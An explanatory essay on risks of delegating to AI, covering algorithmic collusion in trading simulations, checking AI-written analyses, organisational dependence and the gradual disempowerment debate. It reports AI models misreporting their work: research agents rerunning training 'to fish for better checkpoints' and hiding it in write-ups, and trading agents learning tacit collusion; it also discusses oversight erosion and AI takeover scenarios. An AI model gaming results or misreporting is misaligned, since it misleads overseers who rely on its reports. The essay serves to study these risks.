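Programs can also come to act alike because doing so is profitable. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated speculation by programs that had some information about an asset's value and traded by reinforcement learning. Such programs try different actions, record how much each one earns and gradually favour the most profitable. They learned to earn more than they would have in a competitive market, although they didn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate.

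They did so by trading too little on the information they had. For example, two programs might both have information that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. If both buy heavily, the price soon approaches $110 and neither earns much. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and both earn more. But each could earn even more by buying heavily while the other buys slowly, so something has to keep both of them buying slowly.

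In one of the two mechanisms that Dou and colleagues identify, the threat of retaliation discourages trading programs from competing aggressively. A program learns that an unusually large price move tends to mean that a rival has traded heavily, and it responds by trading heavily for a while. Both programs' profits fall, so each learns that competing aggressively costs more than it gains.

This mechanism works only if a program can infer its rival's behaviour from the price. According to an early version of the study, Dou and colleagues found it when random trading added little noise to prices and many of the other investors were insensitive to information. With a lot of noise, a program can't distinguish a rival's large order from random trading. If other investors react strongly to information, they push the price towards the asset's true value and leave less profit for the programs to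 protect.

The other mechanism is a flaw in how the programs learn. A simple learning rule looks like this:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest profit − old estimate)

Suppose a program with a learning rate of 0.1 correctly estimates that heavy trading earns $5 on average and light trading $3. It then loses $20 on a heavy trade through bad luck. Its estimate for heavy trading drops to 5 + 0.1 × (−20 − 5) = $2.50. This is below the estimate for light trading, so the program switches to light trading. Because it makes no more heavy trades, it never corrects the low estimate. If good luck had pushed the estimate too high, the program would have kept trading heavily and corrected the error.

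Programs that learn in the same way tend to discard the same strategies, so they can all end up trading lightly and earning more as a group, though none of them punishes or monitors the others. In another version of the paper, Dou and colleagues attribute this to "artificial stupidity". They report that the collusive profits persist even where prices are efficient or some traders know far more than others, which are conditions that rule out retaliation.

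In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be "secret agreements without agreements", or wrongdoing when nobody intends any. The objection is fair, especially for the second mechanism, which is closer to a shared bad habit than to a conspiracy. It would also matter in a court that had to establish an agreement. But the effect on other investors is the same whatever the behavior is called. When informed traders hold back, prices contain less information about what companies are worth, which makes them a worse guide for everyone who relies on them.

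The evidence so far comes from simulations, in which programs can practise the same game many times under stable rules. Real markets change, and high profits can attract new competitors. The findings also apply more directly to firms whose algorithms learn from their own trades than to a customer's language-model agent, which typically follows instructions and doesn't retrain after each purchase.

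### What central banks are simulating

Central banks take these risks seriously but don't think they have materialised yet. In the April letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would endanger the whole financial system, but that the risk was likely to grow, possibly fast.

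Officials repeated the warning in November. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, saw a danger of both volatility and collusion between agents. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve raised the case of traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data, according to *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that month that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control interacting agents.

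The Bank has also considered that AI could make markets calmer. In an earlier policy paper, it warned that firms with similar models and data might take similar positions. But it also thought that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding, as PYMNTS reports in *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. An agent told that its customer is about to retire should trade differently from one whose customer is 25, even if both run on the same model. Whether this happens depends on how much customers tell their agents and how much weight the agents give that information compared with the day's news.

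The Bank of England is studying this with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers will control the conditions and observe how the agents interpret information, divide their money and respond to limits. They want to know what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, and whether that correlation amplifies a market shock.

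The comparison with fixed rules could help show whether language models are more dangerous than the automated strategies that investors already use. The experiment by Ross and colleagues can't show this, because their AI traders faced only random traders. Project Logos could also vary one feature of the agents at a time. Breeden said in a June speech that the aim was to learn which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding. The simulations might also test remedies, such as market-wide trading halts or agents whose goals include market stability.

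The project has no reported findings yet. The BIS announced it in June 2026 and listed it as ongoing. A project poster lists a working prototype and a report as planned outputs but gives no date. Central banks are therefore relying on much the same small set of academic simulations as everyone else.

Authorities who simulate a market can set a share's true value and see every instruction the traders received, but in a real market they must infer from orders and prices why so many agents are selling. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, argues that AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. If so, supervisors could see a market moving in a direction nobody had chosen and still not know how to change it. In the paper, a working outline, Brunnermeier recommends keeping some markets separate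 so that people can still trade if the automated ones fail.

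## How AI-written analyses are made and checked

A supervisor who wants to know why a market is falling, or a minister or manager with another question, will probably ask for a written analysis. They seldom work with the data themselves, so they depend on the analyst to make sensible choices and to mention the ones that matter. When an AI agent does the analysis, it makes more of these choices, and perhaps nobody knows what they were.

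### From a question to a report

Suppose a city council runs a training course for unemployed people, and an official asks an AI agent whether the course helps them find work. The agent first has to interpret the question, because "find work" could mean any job within six months or one that lasts a year. It then chooses which records to use and cleans them by removing duplicates, dealing with gaps and excluding people who don't belong in the comparison.

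Next, the AI chooses a method. It might compare everyone who took the course with everyone who didn't, or match each person who took it with a similar person who didn't. It writes the code, fixes any errors and perhaps tries several versions. Finally, it picks a result to report. It may write that the course "helped" people when the data show only that those who took it did better.

The official reads perhaps five pages, which give the result and name the method. A decision to exclude data might get half a sentence, or appear only in the code. The versions of the analysis that the agent tried and dropped may not appear anywhere.

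If the agent also frames the question, it may be less likely than a scientist to ask whether the course has no effect. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, 26 language models proposed hypotheses for problems from scientists' own papers. The scientists predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

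### One dataset, different answers

A single data-cleaning choice can determine the result of an analysis. In an invented example, 400 unemployed people enrolled in a course and 600 didn't. Of the 600, 100 were too ill to enrol or work, and 80 of the 400 dropped out.

| Who the agent counts | Course members who found work | Others who found work | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 of 400 (50%) | 250 of 600 (42%) | +8 points |
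| Everyone except people too ill to work | 200 of 400 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | None |
| As above, but without course dropouts | 180 of 320 (56%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | +6 points |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, though people who sign up for a course may be keener to work. The first row compares course members with people who couldn't have taken a job, which makes the course look good. The third removes struggling course members but keeps similar people in the other group. A report could describe any of the three as "We compared course members with other unemployed people."

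Skilled people also reach different answers from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams made different but defensible choices about method.

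An official who asks one agent once gets a single answer, and nothing in it shows her that the result depends on such choices, as seeing all 29 answers would. She could easily ask the agent to repeat the analysis under other assumptions, but she would think to do so only if she knew that the assumptions matter.

An AI agent can keep a full log of its work, including attempts a human analyst might forget, but other people often can't see that log. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research, mostly in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random starting values or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The code shows how to obtain the published result, but not the earlier attempts that a step-by-step record can include.

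### What human decisions added in a social science experiment

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of organising AI-run social science. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose questions, criticise methods and draft papers. In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code that prepared and analysed the data, and the work passed from stage to stage without stopping.

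In the constrained version, fixed code handled the data and the statistics. A person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. They approved the question and method before seeing any results, so they couldn't approve a method because they liked its results.

The researchers ran each version 25 times on each of four datasets, for a total of 200 runs. Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the method could support a causal claim, and whether the text matched the results and cited real sources.

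| Dataset | Runs that failed, unconstrained | Runs that failed, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health records) | 64% | 12% |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 72% | 16% |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 64% | 20% |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty China | 88% | 16% |
| All four | 72% | 16% |

Of the 72 unconstrained failures, 21 were mainly due to invented references or facts and another 18 to text that didn't fit the results. The gap between the versions was widest for the Qing-dynasty registers, which the model had probably seen least about in training. A search of the medical database PubMed returned two results for that dataset and 18,601 for UK Biobank. With 25 runs per cell, though, the differences between datasets could be due to chance.

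One run shows that the human decisions could stop a paper from being published. The agents proposed to test whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation in the body, by comparing rural and urban residents before and after it began. This comparison works only if the two groups were changing in the same way beforehand, and a standard test showed that they weren't. The model's early drafts understated the problem. Later rounds of review gave it more weight, and the person in charge eventually refused to approve publication.

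Zhu and colleagues count a refusal like this as a success. It usefully stops a bad analysis, but the person who asked for the analysis still has no answer. The 16% failure rate therefore does not mean that the other 84% of runs produced sound analyses. In 35% of the constrained runs, the method could not support a causal claim, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had this flaw without counting as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them. Nobody could stop a run in the unconstrained version, so it is fairer to compare the share of runs with an inadequate method, which fell from 69% to 35% with the constraints.

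The main comparison also combines human approval with fixed code. Zhu and colleagues tested them separately in a further 80 runs on two of the datasets. With neither, 70% of runs failed. Human approval alone reduced this to 45%, fixed code alone to 35%, and the two together to 20%. Despite the paper's title, fixed code seems to have helped at least as much as human approval.

Approval prevented 25 failures per 100 runs when the model wrote the code but only 15 with fixed code. If anything, this suggests that approval helps less when the code is fixed, though Zhu and colleagues also see a hint that the two reinforce each other. There were only 20 runs of each kind, so neither pattern is reliable.

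The experiment didn't record how long people spent on each decision or how closely they looked. It is good evidence that a few well-placed decisions can stop bad work, but it can't show whether a person making their hundredth approval of the week would still stop it.

### Write-ups that oversell the work

A write-up can also hide how many attempts an agent made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on AI chips to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method trained models more slowly and, after adjusting for this, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

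The write-ups suggested more. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. If luck gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points too high, even if the method does nothing. During the work, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

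Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. Epoch's researchers found the problems by reading the models' transcripts and checking each result, which takes much of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

AI agents don't always overstate their results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and found no significant misreporting. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. The agents handled the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and dropped attractive claims that failed the agents' own tests.

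The original authors graded the two papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the negative results as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

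The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* describes tests in which AI judges rated almost every hypothesis as acceptable, while experts rated the weak ones harshly.

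Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own solutions in mind. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. Newer models do better work but still fall short of a good employee, at least at Epoch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored an average of 65% on Epoch's own work tasks in October. The 11 tasks included drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those two later models did not meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

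The people who rejected the two AI-run studies had spent months on the same questions. Organisations often turn to an agent because none of their staff have had that much time to spend on a question, so they may have no one equally able to judge the result.

### Invented sources in a government report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. The report cited research that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

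Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before publication. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field.

Letters later released by the department, known as DEWR, show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use certain AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and it acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The known errors therefore came from work that looked clerical, not from the code analysis DEWR had approved.

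Deloitte corrected the report in September 2025 and said its findings and recommendations were unaffected. CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. The findings may well be right, but if removing those sources did not change them, the sources had done little to support them and the footnotes had given readers false assurance.

An expert can recognise an invented book from its title. But if the report had contained a bad exclusion like the one in the council example, Rudge could not have found it by reading the footnotes.

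### Why people may check less

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper based on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

AI-written analyses are hard to check partly because there is so much to review. An agent produces plans, reasoning, code and intermediate results, and a reviewer may need all of them to understand one decision. Agents also work quickly, which adds to the reviewer's load. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a run cost about a dollar and took 20 to 25 minutes, so one such system running continuously could finish about 60 analyses a day. If each analysis needed three approvals, someone would have to make about 180 decisions a day.

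People who receive many such requests may stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They may also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is going on. Suppose the council's agent asks whether it may exclude 80 people who left the course early. An official who had cleaned the data herself would know who they were and might see the problem. If she has only been approving requests, the exclusion may look like routine data cleaning, and automation bias makes her more likely to agree.

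Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next model may then produce more of them, which would make careful review even harder.

Some parts of this argument have better support than others. Experiments show that people often accept wrong answers, but there is less evidence that long-term use of AI erodes their ability to catch them. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on fatigue from working with agents comes from developers' own accounts. The law students who reviewed debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they were observed for only one session.

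Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to approve actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them. These replies are reasonable, but they don't rule out a simpler adaptation, in which people justifiably check less because the tools have improved.

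### Fewer errors, and fewer of them caught

Suppose an AI-written report contains 200 factual claims, and the tool gets 3% of them wrong. A reviewer checks a quarter of the claims, chosen at random, and catches 80% of the errors among them. Later the council buys a better tool that gets only 1% wrong. The reviewer comes to trust it and checks only 5% of the claims. On average:

errors left = claims × error rate × (1 − share checked × share caught when checked)

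| | First tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 6 | 2 |
| Claims checked | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Errors left | 4.8 | 1.92 |

The first tool makes six errors, and about five remain after the reviewer checks the report. The better tool makes two, and on average almost two remain. The final report now has fewer than half as many errors, but the share that the reviewer catches has fallen from 20% to 4%.

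Checking fewer claims may still be worthwhile. If the reviewer had kept checking a quarter of the claims, 1.6 errors would have remained in each report instead of 1.92. She now does 40 fewer checks per report, which saves nearly seven hours if each check takes ten minutes.

However, she also learned from the checks how reliable the tool was. She used to catch more than one error per report on average, but now she catches about one error in every 12 reports. If the council asks about an unfamiliar subject and the error rate goes back to 3%, each report will contain nearly six errors after her review, more than with the first tool. She will catch about one error in every four reports, which she could easily put down to bad luck. The council would then be less able to notice that its analyses were getting worse.

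### Forecasts that events can check

Some analyses, such as forecasts, can be checked against events even if no one reviews the work behind them. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which made it hard to say what their expertise amounted to. A forecasting contest avoids this problem by asking people for probabilities and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known.

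AI systems now do very well in forecasting contests. *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian translation of an Economist article published in Jutarnji list, reports that they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that people still held second and third place in late August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

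*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten, trailing the professionals by about 12 points per question. Choosing good bots evidently matters, and people can do this because the contest scores them.

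These results are a strong argument for delegation. An official who trusts her own guess over a forecaster with such a record will probably have less accurate beliefs, and accurate beliefs are part of agency. She can also know how often the system has been right without following each step of a forecast.

The argument is weaker for questions whose answers are never observed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats top forecasters on standard questions, but notes that its skill is less certain on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The council's question is similar, because it depends on what would have happened to the same people without the course. Nobody will observe that, so a good record on elections and sales figures is only indirect evidence that the agent's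 answer is right.

### Answers without understanding

In mathematics, software can check every step of a suitably written proof, so catching errors need not depend on a tired reviewer. Even so, in September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the field's highest honours, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which objects to how companies use AI. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim, human understanding, and that the companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark harms the field.

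Their argument applies most clearly to research, where people often want to know why something is true. A council deciding only whether to fund a course for another year might reasonably settle for a reliable yes or no. But if unemployment doubles or the course moves online, the official will need to know why the course worked to judge whether it still will. She could ask the agent again, but she may not realise that the change matters unless she understands the first answer.

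## How reliance becomes hard to undo

An organisation that has just bought an AI tool can usually cancel it and go back to its old way of working. A few years later, sensible decisions about staff, deadlines and training may have made it too dependent on the tool to go back, even though nobody chose that dependence.

### From convenience to dependence

Suppose a firm has 20 analysts who each write five reports a month. It buys an AI tool that lets each of them write ten. For the first year the firm keeps all 20 analysts, so it could drop the tool and still write its usual 100 reports a month.

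Over the next two years, ten analysts leave for ordinary reasons. The firm doesn't replace them, because the other ten can write 100 reports with the tool. Clients who used to wait two weeks now expect a report in two days. Then another four experienced analysts leave, and the firm hires four graduates who have only ever worked with AI and could write just two reports a month without it.

| | Analysts | Reports a month with AI | Reports a month without AI |
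|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 20 | – | 100 |
| Year 1 | 20 | up to 200 | 100 |
| Year 3 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Year 6 | 10, including four graduates | 100 | 38 |

By the sixth year, the firm would need 13 more experienced analysts to write 100 reports by hand. They may be hard to find, since other firms have also stopped training new ones. Nobody has used the old checklists for years, and clients would have to accept slower work. If an experienced analyst costs $8,000 a month, returning to manual work would cost over $100,000 a month, so the firm might keep the tool even if its price rose to many times the original.

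There is good evidence that AI can save time, for example from the studies of customer-support agents and of law students reviewing debt cases. It is less clear that firms have responded by hiring fewer junior staff. Researchers have tested this by comparing "exposed" jobs, in which language models could do many of the tasks, with other jobs. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and other Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell relative to other jobs after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the same jobs was more stable.

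*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a research review, gives the relative fall as 13%. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives it as 16%, apparently from another version of the study. The fall is measured relative to young people's employment in other jobs, so a figure of 13% doesn't mean that 13% of the exposed jobs disappeared. If young people's employment in other jobs grew by 5%, for example, a 13% relative fall would mean about 9% fewer young people in the exposed ones.

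*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also describes a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger of firms that adopted AI. Junior employment in the firms fell relative to senior employment, mainly because they hired fewer juniors, not because more left. The invented firm shrinks in much the same way, without dismissing anyone.

Other research casts doubt on AI as the cause. Chandar found no systematic difference between more and less exposed jobs in a large US household survey. Some of the fall may also come from a general slowdown in hiring, which hits people just starting out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that the deterioration began before the chatbot's release. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with data up to September 2026, again estimates a fall for young workers in exposed jobs. There is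 moderate evidence of a fall for these workers, but only weak evidence that AI is the main reason.

Fewer junior jobs would also mean fewer chances to learn, but the juniors who do get hired might learn faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* suggests that a good AI assistant could give a new analyst explanations and examples that used to take months to pick up. But Matt Beane, who studies how people learn at work, warns in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that AI speeds up senior engineers but can deprive younger ones of the chance to work alongside them.

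HR Dive reports that half of the employees in a survey by GoTo, an IT firm, said they relied too much on AI at work, and a smaller share said they couldn't function without it. This is weak evidence of dependence, because people may misjudge how well they could work without AI. The customer-support agents, for example, still worked quickly when their AI was down.

The evidence is weakest on whether old procedures lapse and what it takes to restore them. It is mostly expert opinion and older cases, such as the automated plants that Bainbridge described. Janet Rafner, a management researcher, told Communications of the ACM that unchecked deskilling can erode an organisation's capacity as well as individual expertise. Her colleague Jacob Sherson expects the damage to be "visible only in hindsight". If he is right, a firm might discover how much it depended on an AI tool only after losing it.

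### Changing supplier or working without AI

In its sixth year, the invented firm could perhaps switch to another company's AI model within a week, which would protect it if its supplier raised prices or went bankrupt. But without AI, it could still write only 38 reports a month. Another firm might need a year to switch because it had built all its software around one supplier, yet still employ enough experienced people to manage without AI in the meantime.

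A second supplier protects a firm from outages only if the two fail at different times. Suppose each is down for 1% of the year. If their failures are independent, both are down at the same time for 0.01% of the year, or less than an hour. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared data centre, both are down at the same time for about 0.5% of the year, or 44 hours.

Many financial firms may find it hard to switch away from the AI they use. The Bank of England's AI Consortium brings together people from banks, technology companies and research institutes to discuss AI in British finance. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one of its working groups surveyed members' professional contacts to study concentration. The results suggested that firms had few alternatives, particularly for AI models and the computing power to run them. Firms also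 relied more on models hosted by suppliers than on models they ran themselves, and a supplier can withdraw a hosted model at any time.

The minutes don't include the number of firms that rely on each supplier. The survey covered the members' own network, and the views are theirs, not the Bank's. The survey is reasonable evidence that people who work in finance see a problem, but it doesn't measure the problem's size.

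Another of the consortium's groups considered how trouble might spread. A supplier's failure could put many firms in difficulty within minutes, but everyone would notice. If a shared model makes the same subtle mistake at every firm, the error could spread slowly and become visible only when someone compares the firms. Each firm might pass its own tests while problems in the financial system as a whole became harder to detect. The group therefore proposed that supervisors ask whether the whole system can observe, test and contain AI, as well as whether each firm can use it safely.

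### When two models disappeared for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had ordered the company that evening to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the order gave no details. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that customers got the models back on 1 July, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls, still without explaining them.

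The episode shows that customers can lose a hosted model overnight for reasons that neither they nor the supplier control. But it is a poor test of whether they could work without AI. Stan (2026) noted in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order came three days after the models' launch, which left customers almost no time to reorganise their work around them. Anthropic's other models also remained available, so customers could go back to the one they had used the week before.

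There is little public record of what customers did during those 19 days, but spending data from August offer a hint. *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic's Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* (Wright, 2026) reports that Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. The figures came from the financial technology company Ramp and covered 70,000 businesses. Businesses told Ramp they spent less on Fable 5 mainly because of its price.

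Many businesses evidently didn't need the most advanced model, so they could probably have coped without it in June. But the data come from after the withdrawal, and some businesses may have avoided Fable 5 because they had already lost it once. A better test of dependence on one supplier would be the loss of all its models after businesses had used them for a year, though that would mostly show how quickly they could switch to another supplier. To show whether they could work without AI, they would have to lose every supplier at once, or rehearse doing so.

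### The gradual disempowerment argument

Society as a whole could become dependent in a similar way, according to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They call this gradual disempowerment, to distinguish it from scenarios in which a powerful AI suddenly seizes control. Their argument has four parts:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
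2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition rewards those who delegate more to AI.
4. Human influence therefore shrinks, without any single decision to give it up.

The first premise starts from a government's need for workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it. Because of this need, the government has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, even between elections. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this implicit influence that people have over government from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice. In a later post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that civilisation serves human interests mostly because people are useful.

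"Most" is hard to establish. Governments also support pensioners and people who are too ill to work. But pensioners can vote, and many have working relatives who would object if the state abandoned them, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed almost no one's work.

The second premise is largely a prediction. The argument depends on a very large fall in demand for people's work, with AI replacing most human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and government. The dispute over junior hiring shows how hard it has been so far to detect even a small fall.

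Competition can make reliance on AI hard to undo. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a report from $100 to $60, and competitors lower their price to $70. A firm that still does everything by hand loses $30 on each report if it matches that price. It must delegate work to AI or close, even if its owners want to keep humans in control. Competing governments could face similar pressure, for example if an army that waits for human approval loses to one that doesn't.

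An institution with fewer reasons to serve people might still do so, because voters, owners and courts can compel it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these controls could weaken together. People who profit from AI could pay for media that promote delegating more to it, voters could come to favour such delegation, and new laws could then make it more profitable. They argue that the resulting loss of human agency could become effectively irreversible. Much of the published debate is about whether voters, owners and courts would still be able to compel institutions to serve people.

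### Would owners and leaders keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, objects that even if nobody earned a wage, the profits from AI would still go to the people who owned the companies and machines. Their AI systems could invest the money for them, and the state could tax any income that went to AI. Economic power would stay with humans, though possibly only a small elite.

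In his comment *Also very rough response*, Kulveit answered that ownership and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them. The objector pointed out that this is already true. Another participant replied on Kulveit's behalf that people have more to lose when they can't work, because someone who loses their savings today can still earn a living. He also noted that the law barred most Americans and Canadians from investing in the leading AI companies. But such rules would keep out most AI systems too, so they explain how wealth could concentrate among a few people better than they explain how it could pass to AI. The example is also out of date, since Anthropic went public in November 2026.

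*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control when they could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen. Kulveit doubts that formal power guarantees real power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has little say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. An AI that works for a government might likewise serve the institution, while the government's nominal head just approves what the AI does.

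A critic in the same discussion disputes the comparison, because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. If AI gained power that way, it would look more like a sudden takeover than gradual disempowerment. Although the king's position today is good evidence that someone can keep a title without the power, it gives little reason to think that nobody would notice the power being lost.

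### Would votes and better AI protect people?

People could still vote, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. Kulveit and colleagues don't expect elections to disappear, but they worry that politicians would rely on AI to choose and draft laws, and that AI would produce much of the culture that shapes what voters want. People would still decide what to watch and read, but in Kulveit's view culture largely forms the tastes behind those choices. One of his co-authors worries most that people could come to believe it is good to give AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible. If they did, they would approve their own loss of influence in a fair vote.

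Reliance that is hard to undo might not be bad if the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what the people it serves would want. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people can be selfish and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This is a strong objection to treating every delegation as a loss. For example, an official who gets better advice may be more able to act on her values.

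Kulveit replies by asking whom the AI serves. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, people may end up approving decisions that none of them made. If it serves the president, the president gains nearly dictatorial power. An AI can do exactly what its user wants and still leave everyone else with less influence.

The objector guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is a tenth as likely as a small elite taking power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. Both sides agree that most people could lose influence, and for those people it may matter little whether power goes to AI or to a few hundred of its owners.

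Gradual change should also give people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they will understand the problem better once it begins, and can then use AI to help solve it. The co-author replies that people may knowingly accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for now and leaves AI in charge later, and that each deal pressures others to do the same. Even if the invented firm's managers noticed in the third year that they were dependent, they could still find it too expensive to go back.

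Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and organised resistance. There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community. But people can oppose a nearby data centre and still rely on AI at work, so the poll is weak evidence that they would resist delegating to AI. Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to make the future safe, and he thinks conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI could itself cause some of the most serious disruption.

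### The November 2026 dispute

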